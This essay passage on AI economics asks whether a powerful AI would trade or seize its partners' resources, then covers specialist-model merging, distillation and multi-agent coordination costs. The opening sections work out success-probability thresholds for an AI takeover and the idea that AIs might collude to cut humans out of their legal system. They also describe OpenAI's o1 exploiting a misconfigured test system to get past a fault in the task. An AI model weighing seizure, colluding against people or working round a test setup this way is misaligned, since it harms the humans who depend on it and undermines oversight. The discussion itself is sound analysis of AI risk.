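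Whether A attacks depends on what it could seize as much as on what it would lose by failing, and the prize needn't be a hundred times larger than the gains from trade. In the example of A and B, suppose each proof is worth two designs, the number A must give up to make one. A day's output is then worth 1,000 designs to A without trade, 1,150 with trade and 2,000 if it seizes B's machines. If a failed attack only ends the trade, attacking pays when A's chance of success is above 15 per cent. If A also loses its own machines when it fails, the chance must be above 57.5 per cent. Under the licence, A's day is worth 1,250 designs, and the two thresholds rise to 25 and 62.5 per cent. A better trading arrangement therefore makes attack less attractive, but A would still attack at a much lower chance of success than a cautious partner would like.

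Yudkowsky's ratio also depends on what the AI wants. Utilons measure value to the AI, so an AI with modest aims might get 900 from trade and 1,000 from owning everything. Seizure would then need more than a 90 per cent chance of success to be worth attempting, even if failure carried no penalty beyond the lost trade. Yudkowsky doubts that companies will stop at building AIs like that. He writes that if OpenAI built one that went off to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

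He supports this with a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. A fault kept the target program from starting, so o1 found a misconfigured part of the test system, started the program and had it print the answer. The case shows that training a model to solve hard problems can make it persistent. It doesn't show that o1 had a goal of gaining more resources for itself, since someone had given it the task. But even if most AIs are easily satisfied, one ambitious AI with a good enough chance of success is enough for an attack to happen.

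The chance that seizure would succeed can also change while AI systems are trading. An AI that needs a 10 per cent chance to make seizure worthwhile, but currently has 2 per cent, will do better by trading. Years of honest trading might therefore show only that its chance is still too low. This matters most when the chance can jump suddenly, since one discovery could raise it from 2 per cent to 90 before the AI's partners know about it. If the chance rose gradually, they would have more time to notice and strengthen their defences.

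### Whether law and compromise cost less than war

Yudkowsky was commenting on the post in which Hanson pointed to today's "systems of peace and property". Hanson wrote that the winners of conflicts within those systems rarely hurt others much by spending what they have won. For example, a company that invents a better engine may ruin its competitors, but its shareholders usually spend the profits on things like houses rather than on raising an army.

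This explains why seizure is rare today, but it doesn't answer the question about an AI that alone has nanotechnology. Hanson replied to that question that if "unfriendly AI" meant an AI that sees itself in a total war, then of course it would fight and not trade, but Yudkowsky hadn't yet defined the term. Hanson later compared the situation to a person who announces that he is going to squash an ant, and who could be in serious trouble if he has greatly underestimated what the ant can do in return.

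Yudkowsky expected an indifferent AI to take everything if it got the chance, unless it had already entered into some kind of binding treaty. AIs might make treaties binding by examining each other's source code or monitoring each other continuously. People can't do the first and are often bad at the second.

Hanson, too, thought AIs might reveal their inner workings to show that they would keep a promise. He added that purely selfish traders would need somewhat greater spending on policing than people do, but "not vastly greater." Yudkowsky replied that his concern about the drawbacks of selfishness applied to people, who have limited attention. An AI could watch all its investments at once and inspect the code of its advisers. For the same reason, he feared that a group of AIs would have no trouble agreeing to cut humans out of their legal system. The tools that let two AIs trust each other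 in trade could also help them plan an attack on a third.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, thinks peaceful arrangements are more durable than this suggests. He argues that systems of law, compromise and trade emerge fairly reliably when parties with different values and amounts of power have to live together. In his view, working within the law is usually more efficient than going to war, even for a very powerful party. Some AIs may coordinate much better with each other than with everyone else, but he doesn't think this has to lead to a coup or bring down the legal system. He also expects AIs to get better at coordinating gradually, so that people can see power concentrating and respond before it goes too far.

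Barnett claims that the gains from trade and the losses from a failed seizure are usually large enough to make seizure a bad bet. Plenty of historical cases support this for parties of roughly similar strength, because fighting destroys much of what they want and either side may lose. The European conquest of the Americas suggests that the claim can fail when one side is much stronger. An AI project that is only 2x ahead of its rivals looks more like a party to an even contest, especially if its rivals would act together against it. One that is hundreds of times ahead could be in the conquerors' position, and keeping an agreement that required little sacrifice when it was weaker might now require a large one.

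Someone also has to enforce the law. If a world authority can defeat any AI that breaks the rules, A can safely license its software to B, and neither has to spend an hour a day on guard. But that authority would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Yudkowsky suggested a similar fallback if no AI could improve fast enough to take over. Uploaded minds might set up a constitutional system in which a majority vote controlled the highest level of access to the computers everyone ran on.

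Without such an authority, the AIs would have to enforce the rules on each other, as countries mostly do now. Each would need enough power to deter an attack, or allies willing to help. They would remain under separate authorities, but would spend some of the gains from trade on weapons and inspections. If A attacked B, the others would have to decide whether defending B was worth more to them than a share of B's machines.

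## Returns to specialization when skills can be copied

When AI B ran A's software on equally good machines, neither had a comparative advantage any more, and they stopped trading proofs for designs. But people with equal abilities still gain from specializing. Two identical workers who spend a few years in different jobs develop different skills, and each may then want to buy what the other makes. Copies of one AI model could also develop different skills this way, which would give them a reason to trade, provided they also had separate owners.

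### Why identical workers specialize

Adam Smith, in *Of The Division of Labor* (1776), claimed that a philosopher and a street porter were probably much alike until they were six or eight years old. He thought that differences in talent came mostly from people doing different jobs.

Adam Smith's best-known example is a pin factory. An untrained man working alone might make one pin a day and certainly couldn't make twenty. Ten men who split the roughly eighteen steps between them made more than 48,000 a day, or 4,800 each.

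Smith gave three reasons for the difference. First, people who repeat one task get faster at it. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred a day, while boys who had never done any other work could make more than 2,300. Second, specialists lose less time switching between tasks. Third, someone who thinks about a single task all day is more likely to find a better way to do it. Smith describes a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine, and who tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine so that it worked the valve while he played with his friends.

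Sherwin Rosen's *Specialization and Human Capital* (1983) added a reason to specialize that doesn't depend on practice. According to the summary in *Specialization under Uncertainty* (Kovrijnykh and Kovrijnykh, 2004), learning a skill has a fixed cost, so the return on learning it rises the more someone uses it. A surgeon who operates every day gets more from medical school than one who operates once a month.

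Suppose that 1,000 workers have 2,000 hours each this year and that an employer needs two skills, each of which takes 400 hours to learn. People have to learn separately, but an AI can learn once and pass the result to its copies:

| How 1,000 workers acquire the two skills | Hours left for work |
|---|---|
| Every person learns both | 1,200,000 |
| Half the people learn one skill and half learn the other | 1,600,000 |
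| One AI learns both, and the other 999 are copies of it | 1,999,200 |
| Two AIs learn one skill each, and the owner copies both | 1,999,200 |

Specializing saves the people 400,000 hours but doesn't save the AIs any, because they need 800 hours of learning in total either way. If one model can hold both skills without getting worse at either, Rosen's reason for specializing almost disappears. If it can't, the owner has to keep two models instead of one, but still doesn't need a trading partner.

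Copying also weakens two of Smith's reasons. A new copy starts with all the practice of the original, and an owner who wants to avoid switching between tasks can keep some copies on each kind of work. His point about invention is harder to dismiss, because copies that work on different problems may discover different things.

Kovrijnykh and Kovrijnykh also explain why people don't specialize more. In their model, identical workers choose which skills to learn before they know which of two industries will do well. Workers who dislike risk may learn both trades so that they can move, even though this leaves them less productive in each. They specialize less than they would if they could share their incomes. A company that owned specialist AIs in both industries would collect both incomes, so it could let each AI specialize fully. In this respect, a single owner might have more specialized workers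 than a market would.

### Why larger markets have more specialist firms

Smith argued that specialization also depends on how many customers there are. A nailer in the Scottish Highlands could make a thousand nails a day, or 300,000 a year, but he couldn't sell even one day's output in a year. Highland families did most jobs for themselves.

Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, built a theory of firms on this idea. He asked why many industries stay competitive. If dividing work more finely always makes it cheaper, the largest firm in an industry should be able to undercut the others until it has a monopoly. He argued that a firm performs many functions and only some of them get cheaper with scale. Others get more expensive, and a wider range of functions gives managers more to coordinate.

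While an industry is small, each firm has to do nearly everything itself. As the industry grows, firms hand the functions that get cheaper with scale to a specialist that serves them all. Stigler's example was the Birmingham gun trade around 1860. A master gun-maker usually owned only a warehouse. He bought barrels, locks, triggers and bayonets from independent makers, then passed them to a long series of craftsmen who each did one step of the assembly.

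Stigler's statistics were weaker evidence than this example, and he acknowledged that they weren't conclusive. The share of American manufacturing companies in which one plant's output was another's raw material fell from 13 per cent in 1919 to 10 per cent in 1937. *Market size and vertical integration* (Elberfeld, 2002) later confirmed the prediction in a formal model of markets where firms compete and new ones can enter freely.

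AI models fit Stigler's account well, because most of the cost of a specialized model comes before anyone uses it. Suppose a model that checks shipping documents costs $100,000 to train and saves 9 cents per document compared with a general model. The model pays for itself after about 1.1 million documents. One shipping line may never have that many, but a supplier that serves fifty shipping lines probably will.

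Stigler's theory gives a good reason to expect companies that sell specialized AI to other companies, but less reason to expect a different company for each specialty. The same supplier could train one model for customs forms and another for insurance claims, and sell both. The growing difficulty of managing more specialties would limit how many it added, but that difficulty might be smaller when the workers are AIs.

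### Hanson's claim that adapted copies may not merge

Carl Shulman suggested that an organization of ems could keep one em as the original and make short-lived copies of it for each job. Every copy would start from the same saved state and would not have time to develop goals of its own.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that this arrangement could greatly reduce innovation. Copies improve by adapting to different tasks, and there may be no easy way to merge those adaptations into one mind. He wrote that the em that is best on average across all tasks "may be much worse at each task than the best em for that task." An organization that insisted on a single original would lose to competitors that let their copies specialize.

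Hanson did expect a lot of copying. In an addition to the same post, he wrote that em labour markets would have an efficient scale of training, and that all the workers in some range of tasks would be copies of one intensely trained em. He thought those copies would find it a bit easier to agree on values, but he saw no particular reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

The number of different minds an economy needs then depends largely on how wide a range of tasks one trained mind can do. If each can do only one job, such as chemistry, the economy needs thousands of them. But if one mind can do chemistry, freight planning and grid management nearly as well as the best specialists, one training run could efficiently serve much of the economy.

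In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which many AI systems, each built for a limited job, work together on larger ones. The essay *AGIs as collectives* contrasts this with a group of similar AGIs, each of which could fill almost any role and might have large-scale goals of its own. It also argues that the parts of a single AI, if trained together, will probably cooperate more efficiently than separate AIs, but that a group of separate AIs would be easier to reorganize.

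Drexler's picture involves many services, but one supplier could own them all. The drug company might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict side effects and a third to draft applications to regulators. It could rent them from three suppliers who bargain separately or from one that owns all three, and the services would do the same work either way.

### How specialized models compare with general ones

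Hanson was writing about ems, which nobody can build yet. Developers can partly test the claim with language models by copying one, training the copies for different jobs and then trying to recombine them.

Models tuned for one field often do worse in that field than general models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 24 general models and four science models on questions that require scientific knowledge and the ability to interpret visual evidence from experiments. The general models averaged 37.3 per cent and the science models 25.0 per cent. The paper notes that the models also differ in size and training, which confounds the comparison.

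*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two Llama models of the same size, 8 billion parameters (weights). One is a general model, and the other, UltraMedical, is tuned for medicine. UltraMedical did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident. The tuning seemed to make it rely too heavily on a few internal components that respond to jargon.

Specialist models have an advantage in medical imaging, but much of it doesn't seem hard to copy. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models were better at answering questions about images when every model was used as supplied. On most datasets, a little extra training brought the general models close to or above the level of the best medical specialist model. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) also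 notes a lack of conclusive evidence from everyday clinical practice that medical models consistently do better than general ones.

Specialization may still be useful despite these results, because some of the specialized models may have been poorly trained, and a general model may win because it is newer or larger. A better test is to train several copies of one model, each for a different field.

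Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes into separate specialists in mathematics, code and following instructions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Every specialist improved in its own field. At the largest size, 9 billion parameters, the instruction specialist gained about 6 points on its own tests and lost more than 2 in mathematics. Image models show a similar pattern. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that training on a mixture of tasks gave balanced results, but the model did worse on some tasks than it could have.

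Hanson therefore seems right that a model trained for one task will usually do that task better than an equally large model trained for everything. A much larger general model may still beat the specialist, but it will take more computing power to run.

### What averaging the weights loses

The simplest way to merge two trained copies is to average their weights. This needs no further training, but a weight that helps one specialist may hurt another.

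In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance was lost when six specialist models were merged into one. All six were trained from the same starting model, in fields that included general reasoning, image perception and business tasks that require tools. The starting model averaged 70.1 points across the six fields, and the specialists averaged 73.7, each tested in its own field. Averaging all the specialists' weights produced a model that scored 71.0, which kept only 24 per cent of their gain, and it did worse than the starting model in two fields. The best of the three merging methods tested kept 42 per cent.

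Other tests are also discouraging. Hitit (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tried six merging methods on four base models, using twelve tuned versions of each model and sixteen benchmarks. Most of the more elaborate methods did not notably improve on the base model. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, merged specialists trained for between a quarter of the ideal length and five times that length. Simple averaging got much worse when the specialists had trained too long, but methods that drop some of the changes from training before merging worked best with specialists trained well past the ideal point.

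The losses are smaller if developers plan for the merger. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) trained specialists in five fields using a method meant to keep them from interfering with each other once merged. If each specialist's score in its own field counts as 100, the best merged models averaged 102.9 for the Llama family and 104.6 for Gemma. The best merged Gemma model beat all five specialists in their own fields. A company that owns all the specialists can require this training from the start, but separate companies have little reason to make their models easy to merge with a rival's.

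Adding more specialists also helps less each time. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the gains shrink roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of models merged, and that most of the benefit comes from the first few.

### How several specialists can teach one model

Another way to combine specialists is distillation, which means training a student model to imitate one or more teacher models. In one popular form, the student generates an answer to a question, and the specialist in that field computes the probability it would have given to each word or part of a word in the answer. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

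Li and colleagues found that this can go wrong when several specialists teach at once. The instruction specialist's feedback varied much more than the mathematics specialist's. In a 4-billion-parameter student, that feedback accounted for 94 per cent of the initial push on the weights, even though every field counted equally in training. The student acquired little of the mathematics specialist's advantage.

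Their solution was to multiply each field's feedback by

overall spread ÷ spread in that field

with limits of 0.25 and 4. A field whose feedback is three times as spread out as the overall feedback then counts a third as much. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter models, as the average of two tests in each field:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.2 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
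| The specialist in each field | 64.6 | 56.4 | 64.3 |
| Sum of the three specialists' weight changes | 63.9 | 53.1 | 64.7 |
| Student with feedback from all three | 59.3 | 54.7 | 61.2 |
| Student with rescaled feedback | 63.3 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Student trained on the specialists' written answers | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.2 |

Rescaling recovered most of the gain in mathematics but little of the gain in code. The student trained on the specialists' written answers did best, coming within about 0.1 points of the specialists in mathematics and instructions and beating the code specialist by 3 points. The table shows that one model of the same size can have all three skills with almost no loss. Because that student had a different amount of training from the others, the comparison doesn't prove that written answers are the better teaching method.

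Liang and colleagues got much worse results from written answers, which recovered 11 to 24 per cent of their specialists' gain, probably because their specialists had changed more. Li and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, which tends to keep a model close to where it started. Liang and colleagues first trained each specialist on a large set of example answers, and found that ordinary merging and distillation both work badly once specialists differ greatly from the model they all started from. Their study fits Hanson's claim better than the first one does, since workers who spend years in different jobs may also come to differ greatly.

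Liang and colleagues then developed a method for combining specialists that had diverged. They started the student model from the average of all the weights, which scored poorly but made its next-word predictions more like the specialists'. They trained the student mostly on questions that a specialist could answer and the starting model couldn't, and gave each specialist equal influence. A short final round of training focused on the fields where the student still lagged.

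The resulting student model averaged 73.6 and recovered 97 per cent of the specialists' gain. It beat the perception specialist and trailed each of the others by less than 0.8 points. Four of the six fields used private company tests, so outsiders can't check those scores. An open version of the experiment, with a 4-billion-parameter model and five fields, recovered 97.5 per cent of the gain.

A student model can outperform all its teachers. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a model trained with four specialists beat each of them at that specialist's own task, averaging 58.8 compared with 44.7 for the specialists. But the student also learned from scores on its own attempts, so not all of the improvement came from its teachers.

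On this evidence, Hanson was right that adaptations can be hard to merge, and a combined model is often a little worse than the specialist in each field. "Much worse" looks too pessimistic for the models in these studies. However, the studies combined only a handful of specialists, and an economy has thousands of occupations. The specialists had also finished training before they were combined. If copies kept learning on the job, their owner would have to repeat the process regularly or accept a shared model that was always somewhat out of date. The results are even less informative about ems, because averaging two brains or adjusting one to match another's probabilities might not work at all.

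### Specialists inside one company

AI developers increasingly train specialist models and then combine them into one. Li and colleagues list recent models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and NVIDIA as examples of a single student taught by several specialists. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven such teachers. The specialists are temporary, and the developer ends up with a single model that has most of their skills.

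Developers do this partly because training one model on everything at once is difficult. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that it was hard to balance several fields in one course of reinforcement learning when training a medical model. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) adds that teaching the fields one after another can make the result depend on their order. Specialization is therefore useful during training even when the developer wants the final model to be a generalist.

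The best remaining reason to keep a specialist in permanent use is that a small one is cheaper to run. The MNN-Pocket model has about 0.3 billion parameters and can run on a personal device. As a rough rule, the arithmetic needed to produce each word grows with the number of parameters in use, so a model of that size needs about 1 per cent as much as a 30-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights. For a simple job done a billion times a year, that saving could matter more than a small loss of quality.

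A small model can still have a broad range of skills, however. MNN-Pocket's student learned from four specialists, in code, mathematics, knowledge and instructions. Large models can also save computing power by using only some of their parameters at a time. The model family that Liang and colleagues started from has about 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each word. A narrow model is worth keeping when giving up other skills makes it cheaper, or better at its one job, by enough to justify the cost of training it.

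One company could own all the narrow models worth keeping, just as one owner could buy the drug, freight and grid systems. Even if Hanson is entirely right and the adaptations never merge, the company would only need to store more models and choose one for each job. Specialized workers have to trade because each owns their own skills, but a model doesn't own its weights unless the law or its own power gives it control over them.

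Specialization favours separate owners more strongly when a skill depends on something that owners won't share. A drug company with private trial results may be able to train a chemistry model that nobody else can match. Combining models across companies is also harder than combining them within one. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), the specialists share a design and a vocabulary because they all come from one base model, which makes both weight merging and word-by-word feedback possible. Models from rival companies often share neither a design nor a vocabulary. They could still learn from each other's written answers, if their owners allowed it.

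Separate owners might also be better at finding new ideas, as Hanson's objection to a single original em implies. But one owner can run many different specialists at once, compare their results and copy the best. Independent specialists also don't always innovate well. American production methods later transformed gun-making, and Stigler took this as a sign that Birmingham's network of small workshops had been poorly organized for technical experiments.

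## Communication costs that remain even when everyone shares a goal

A company that owns many specialist AIs still has to coordinate their work. Suppose one company has bought the drug, freight and grid systems, and all three pursue only the company's goals. None would lie to another or hold out for a better deal, but they could still waste a lot of money because each has information the others lack, and sharing all of it takes time.

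### Acting on different information

In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied "teams", groups whose members all want the same outcome but have different information. They analyzed what each member should do given what it knows, and which messages are useful enough to justify the resources needed to send them.

For example, suppose the drug system receives a result each morning showing whether a batch has passed its safety tests and can be shipped, which happens half the time. The freight system has to decide whether to send a refrigerated lorry. A delivery earns the company $10,000, and a wasted trip costs it $4,000. If the two systems never communicate, the best rule is to send a lorry every day, which earns $3,000 a day on average. If the drug system reports the result first, the lorry goes only when a batch is ready, and the average rises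 to $5,000. The message is therefore worth $2,000 a day, and the company should do without it if sending it and waiting for it cost more than that.

A short message takes an AI almost no computation, but the number of possible messages grows quickly as systems are added. If a company had 10,000 systems and each reported to all the others every morning, each would have 9,999 reports to read, and the company would produce about 100 million a day. Most reports would be useless to most readers, but a system can't always tell which ones matter without reading them. A well-run team may therefore leave its members unaware of most of what the others know, and accept that this will sometimes lead to mistakes.

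### Delays and hard problems

Radner later asked how quickly an organization can summarize information if it can hire as many helpers as it likes. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) models each helper as a processor that takes one step to add one number to a running total. One processor needs 1,024 steps to add 1,024 numbers. If 32 processors each add 32 numbers and then combine their totals in pairs, they need 37 steps. With 512 processors it takes 11 steps, and hiring more doesn't help because the processors still have to combine their totals two at a time.

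Adding about a million numbers takes at least 21 steps, compared with 11 for about a thousand. An organization with a thousand times as much to summarize therefore takes about twice as long, even with unlimited staff, and acts on older information. The delay would hardly matter for computers adding up sales figures, but it would matter more if each step required an AI to read two long reports and think for ten minutes. The smaller organization would then take just under two hours and the larger one three and a half. A summary of several summaries may also leave out the one result that mattered, whereas adding numbers loses nothing if the reader needs only the total.

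Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) gives a different reason for organizations to have layers. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest up to a specialist, who may pass the rarest ones up again. Experts then spend their time only on problems that need them. Workers should ask for help more often if communication gets easier, and know more themselves if learning does.

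Garicano's model assumes that knowledge is expensive to acquire, but an owner can copy an AI's knowledge almost for free. The same kind of hierarchy, which passes hard questions upward, could still save money because large models cost more to run. Suppose a small model can answer 90 per cent of questions at 1 cent each, and a large model can answer all of them at $1 each. Sending 1,000 questions to the large model costs $1,000. Trying the small model first costs $10, plus $100 for the questions it passes on. This only works if the small model can identify the questions it can't answer. If it gives wrong answers to half of the hard questions instead of passing them on, the total cost falls to $60, but 50 questions are answered incorrectly.

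### What each layer of management loses

A hierarchy passes orders down as well as problems up. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, attributed the limit on firm size to control loss, the weakening of a leader's intentions as orders pass down through the layers. If each layer passes on 90 per cent of the intention, 53 per cent (0.9⁶) remains after six layers. At 99 per cent per layer, 94 per cent remains.

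The table shows how this could limit a firm in which every manager supervises ten people:

| Layers | Workers at the bottom | Intention left at 90% per layer | Intention left at 99% per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 1 million | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 10 million | 48% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 35% | 90% |

Suppose that a worker who follows the leader's intentions perfectly produces twice what he costs, that output falls in proportion to control loss, and that managers cost nothing. If each layer passes on 90 per cent of the intentions it receives, the firm makes the most profit with six layers and loses money with seven. At 99 per cent, it could employ more workers than there are people on Earth and still be very profitable. Control loss can therefore stop mattering in practice even if communication is imperfect.

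AI could also reduce the number of layers. If each manager could supervise a hundred workers, a firm of a million would need only three layers and would keep 73 per cent of the leader's intention even at the lower rate. The leader could also send the same written order directly to every worker. The remaining losses would come from filling in the details, because an order such as "reduce delivery delays" has to become thousands of decisions about particular lorries, and the leader can't read them all.

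These calculations assume that the quality of communication stays the same. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) simulates what happens when it changes over time, and conjectures that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable and can't recover. A simulation can make this plausible but can't prove it. The conjecture also seems less likely to hold for AI, because an owner who noticed its AI managers drifting could restart them from saved copies.

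Control loss may not limit the size of human firms either. Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed that when workers can't tell when a supervisor is watching, the height of the hierarchy doesn't limit the firm's size. But their result is about workers who would rather not work hard, and it doesn't cover willing workers who misunderstand an order.

### How finely to divide the work

Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that coordination costs usually limit specialization more than the size of the market does. For example, historians who each studied only a few years would know those years better, but they would have to spend more time consulting each other, because events in one period depend on events in others. They can avoid some of this consultation by each studying a longer period.

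The trade-off can be written as

output per member = A·n^θ − λ·n^β

Here n is the number of specialists who divide the work. The first term is the benefit of dividing it more finely, and the second is the cost of coordination. A and λ set the size of the benefit and the cost, while θ and β set how quickly each grows with n. If β is larger than θ, costs eventually overtake benefits, and output per member is highest when

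n = (θA ÷ βλ)^(1/(β − θ))

With A = 10, θ = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 1, the best team has 25 members. If λ falls to 0.1, so that coordination costs a tenth as much, the best team has 2,500:

| Team size | Output per member, λ = 1 | Output per member, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 25 | 25 | 47.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 2,500 | −2,000 | 250 |
| 10,000 | −9,000 | 0 |

Easier communication makes the best team much larger, though still finite. Better knowledge also makes it larger. If A doubles to 20 while λ stays at 1, the best team grows from 25 to 100.

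A change in β can matter even more. With λ back at 1 and A at 10, lowering β from 1 to 0.75 raises the best team size from 25 to about 1,975. If β is 0.5 or less, output per member keeps rising as the team grows, so there is no best size.

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) gives a reason to think AI could lower β. If 100 programs all need custom connections to each other, someone has to maintain 4,950 connections. If they all use one shared standard, there are only 100, because each program needs just one connection however large the system grows.

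Klein and Wieczorek think checking the work would then become the deciding cost. Checking that a freight booking has the right date and price is fairly easy. But a drug plan, a freight plan and a power plan could each pass their own checks and still clash, for example if the drug factory needs to chill a new batch during the hour when the grid system has scheduled repairs. The more often plans interact like this, the less a shared standard helps. They present their argument as a hypothesis, and they founded a company that sells infrastructure for this kind of system.

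Since n measures only the division of labour, the 25 members of the best team could all work for one company or each work for a different one. A company could own forty such teams that rarely communicate with each other. Coordination costs therefore limit how much one worker's job should depend on other workers' jobs. They limit ownership only if the owner has to take part in the coordination, or if buying from an outsider requires less communication than giving orders to an insider.

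### Measurements on teams of AI agents

Researchers can measure some of these costs by giving the same task to one AI agent and to a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone, and the system joins their answers together without checking them.
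- In a centralized team, one agent divides up the task, then checks and combines what the others send back.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debate with each other and try to agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but the other agents can also talk to each other.

Teams and single agents had the same total budget for reasoning, so each member of a team had less to spend. These are the average success rates:

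| Task | Single agent | Best reported team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% |

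Teams did well at financial analysis because the work splits easily. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting job was necessary. Teams whose agents worked independently did worst, succeeding only 17 per cent of the time. Averaged over all tasks and team structures, using a team made almost no difference.

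Single agents took about 7 turns per task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Decentralized teams took 26, centralized teams took 28, and hybrid teams took 44. Single agents had about three times as many successes per token (a word or part of a word) as decentralized or centralized teams, and five times as many as hybrid teams. Since the reasoning budgets were equal, messages between agents presumably account for much of this difference.

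Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows with the number of agents, n, as

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this estimate, six agents would take about 69 turns and ten would take about 157. Doubling the size of a large team would more than triple the turns. However, the estimate mixes teams with different structures. With three agents, an independent team averaged 11 turns and a decentralized one 26, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from how the agents were organized.

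Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed budget, agents have too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. Their tests of larger teams don't fit this very well. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents when they debated. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building apps used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. That result doesn't measure the quality of the apps, and total token use kept rising as the team grew. The best size probably depends too much on the task and the model for any single number to be useful.

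The most robust finding in the study by Kim and colleagues is that teams help less when a single agent is already good at the task. They put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45 per cent. This isn't a strict rule, since decentralized teams did better on office tasks than a single agent with a 63 per cent success rate. If the pattern roughly holds, better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, but people will also give those models harder tasks.

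The study's statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results, though it picked the best structure for 87 per cent of the cases held back to test it. The strongest AI models in the main experiments, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, and later models may coordinate better.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in the same team on web research tasks. For models from all three companies, centralized teams did better with strong workers and a weak coordinator than with weak workers and a strong coordinator. This doesn't necessarily contradict Garicano, who puts the experts at the top, because his experts solve the problems that others can't, while the coordinators in this experiment divided up the work and combined the results. An AI company might need its best models at both the top and the bottom, or only at the bottom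 if the hard part is the work itself.

### Why teams of cooperative agents fail

Agents under one authority can fail even when they all share a goal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) examines agents built on large language models (LLMs) within a single organization. It attributes many of their failures to unreliability, and notes that each agent sees only part of the situation. It recommends retesting agents after every software update, because an update to one can change how the whole group behaves.

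Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of agents at work in seven multi-agent systems. They identified fourteen types of failure, which came from poor system design, agents misunderstanding or ignoring each other, and inadequate checking of the results. Redesigning the system raised success by 9.4 per cent in one test and 15.6 per cent in another. Better organization can therefore help, but many failures remained, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o.

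Their list doesn't cover everything that goes wrong in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared it with failures reported on GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss faults, and found that about 63 per cent of them had no counterpart on the list. Many of those failures happened while people were building, connecting or maintaining the systems, which is work that an experiment with a finished system doesn't measure.

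Communication can also make a team's answer worse. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed runs in fields such as medicine, coding and finance. The runs failed more often because agents didn't correct an error or agreed on the wrong answer than because of mistakes in the first round. Many of the failures began after the agents had seen each other's answers. The study included only failures, so it can't show how often discussion helps.

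*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which agents had to estimate probabilities. In one, agents criticized each other's views until a correct minority gave way. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Human committees also make both mistakes. Copies of one model might be especially prone to these mistakes if they share blind spots, because their agreement is then weaker evidence that they are right.

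### Which of these costs could disappear

Current agents mostly communicate in text. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might instead share their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes its input. This could be much faster and lose less detail, and it should be easiest between copies of the same model. Agents may also get better at handling disagreement and recognizing when a task doesn't need a team, since developers can train them to do both. The measurements from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how large AI teams will eventually be.

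Taking in information would become easier but would still require work. If 1,000 agents each read a different set of 100 documents and then share everything, each has to process 100,000 documents' worth of information. Sharing activations might make each document much easier to absorb, but an agent that absorbs everything saves little work by leaving the reading to others. To keep the benefits of dividing the work, agents have to leave most of what they learn out of their messages, and sometimes they will leave out something important.

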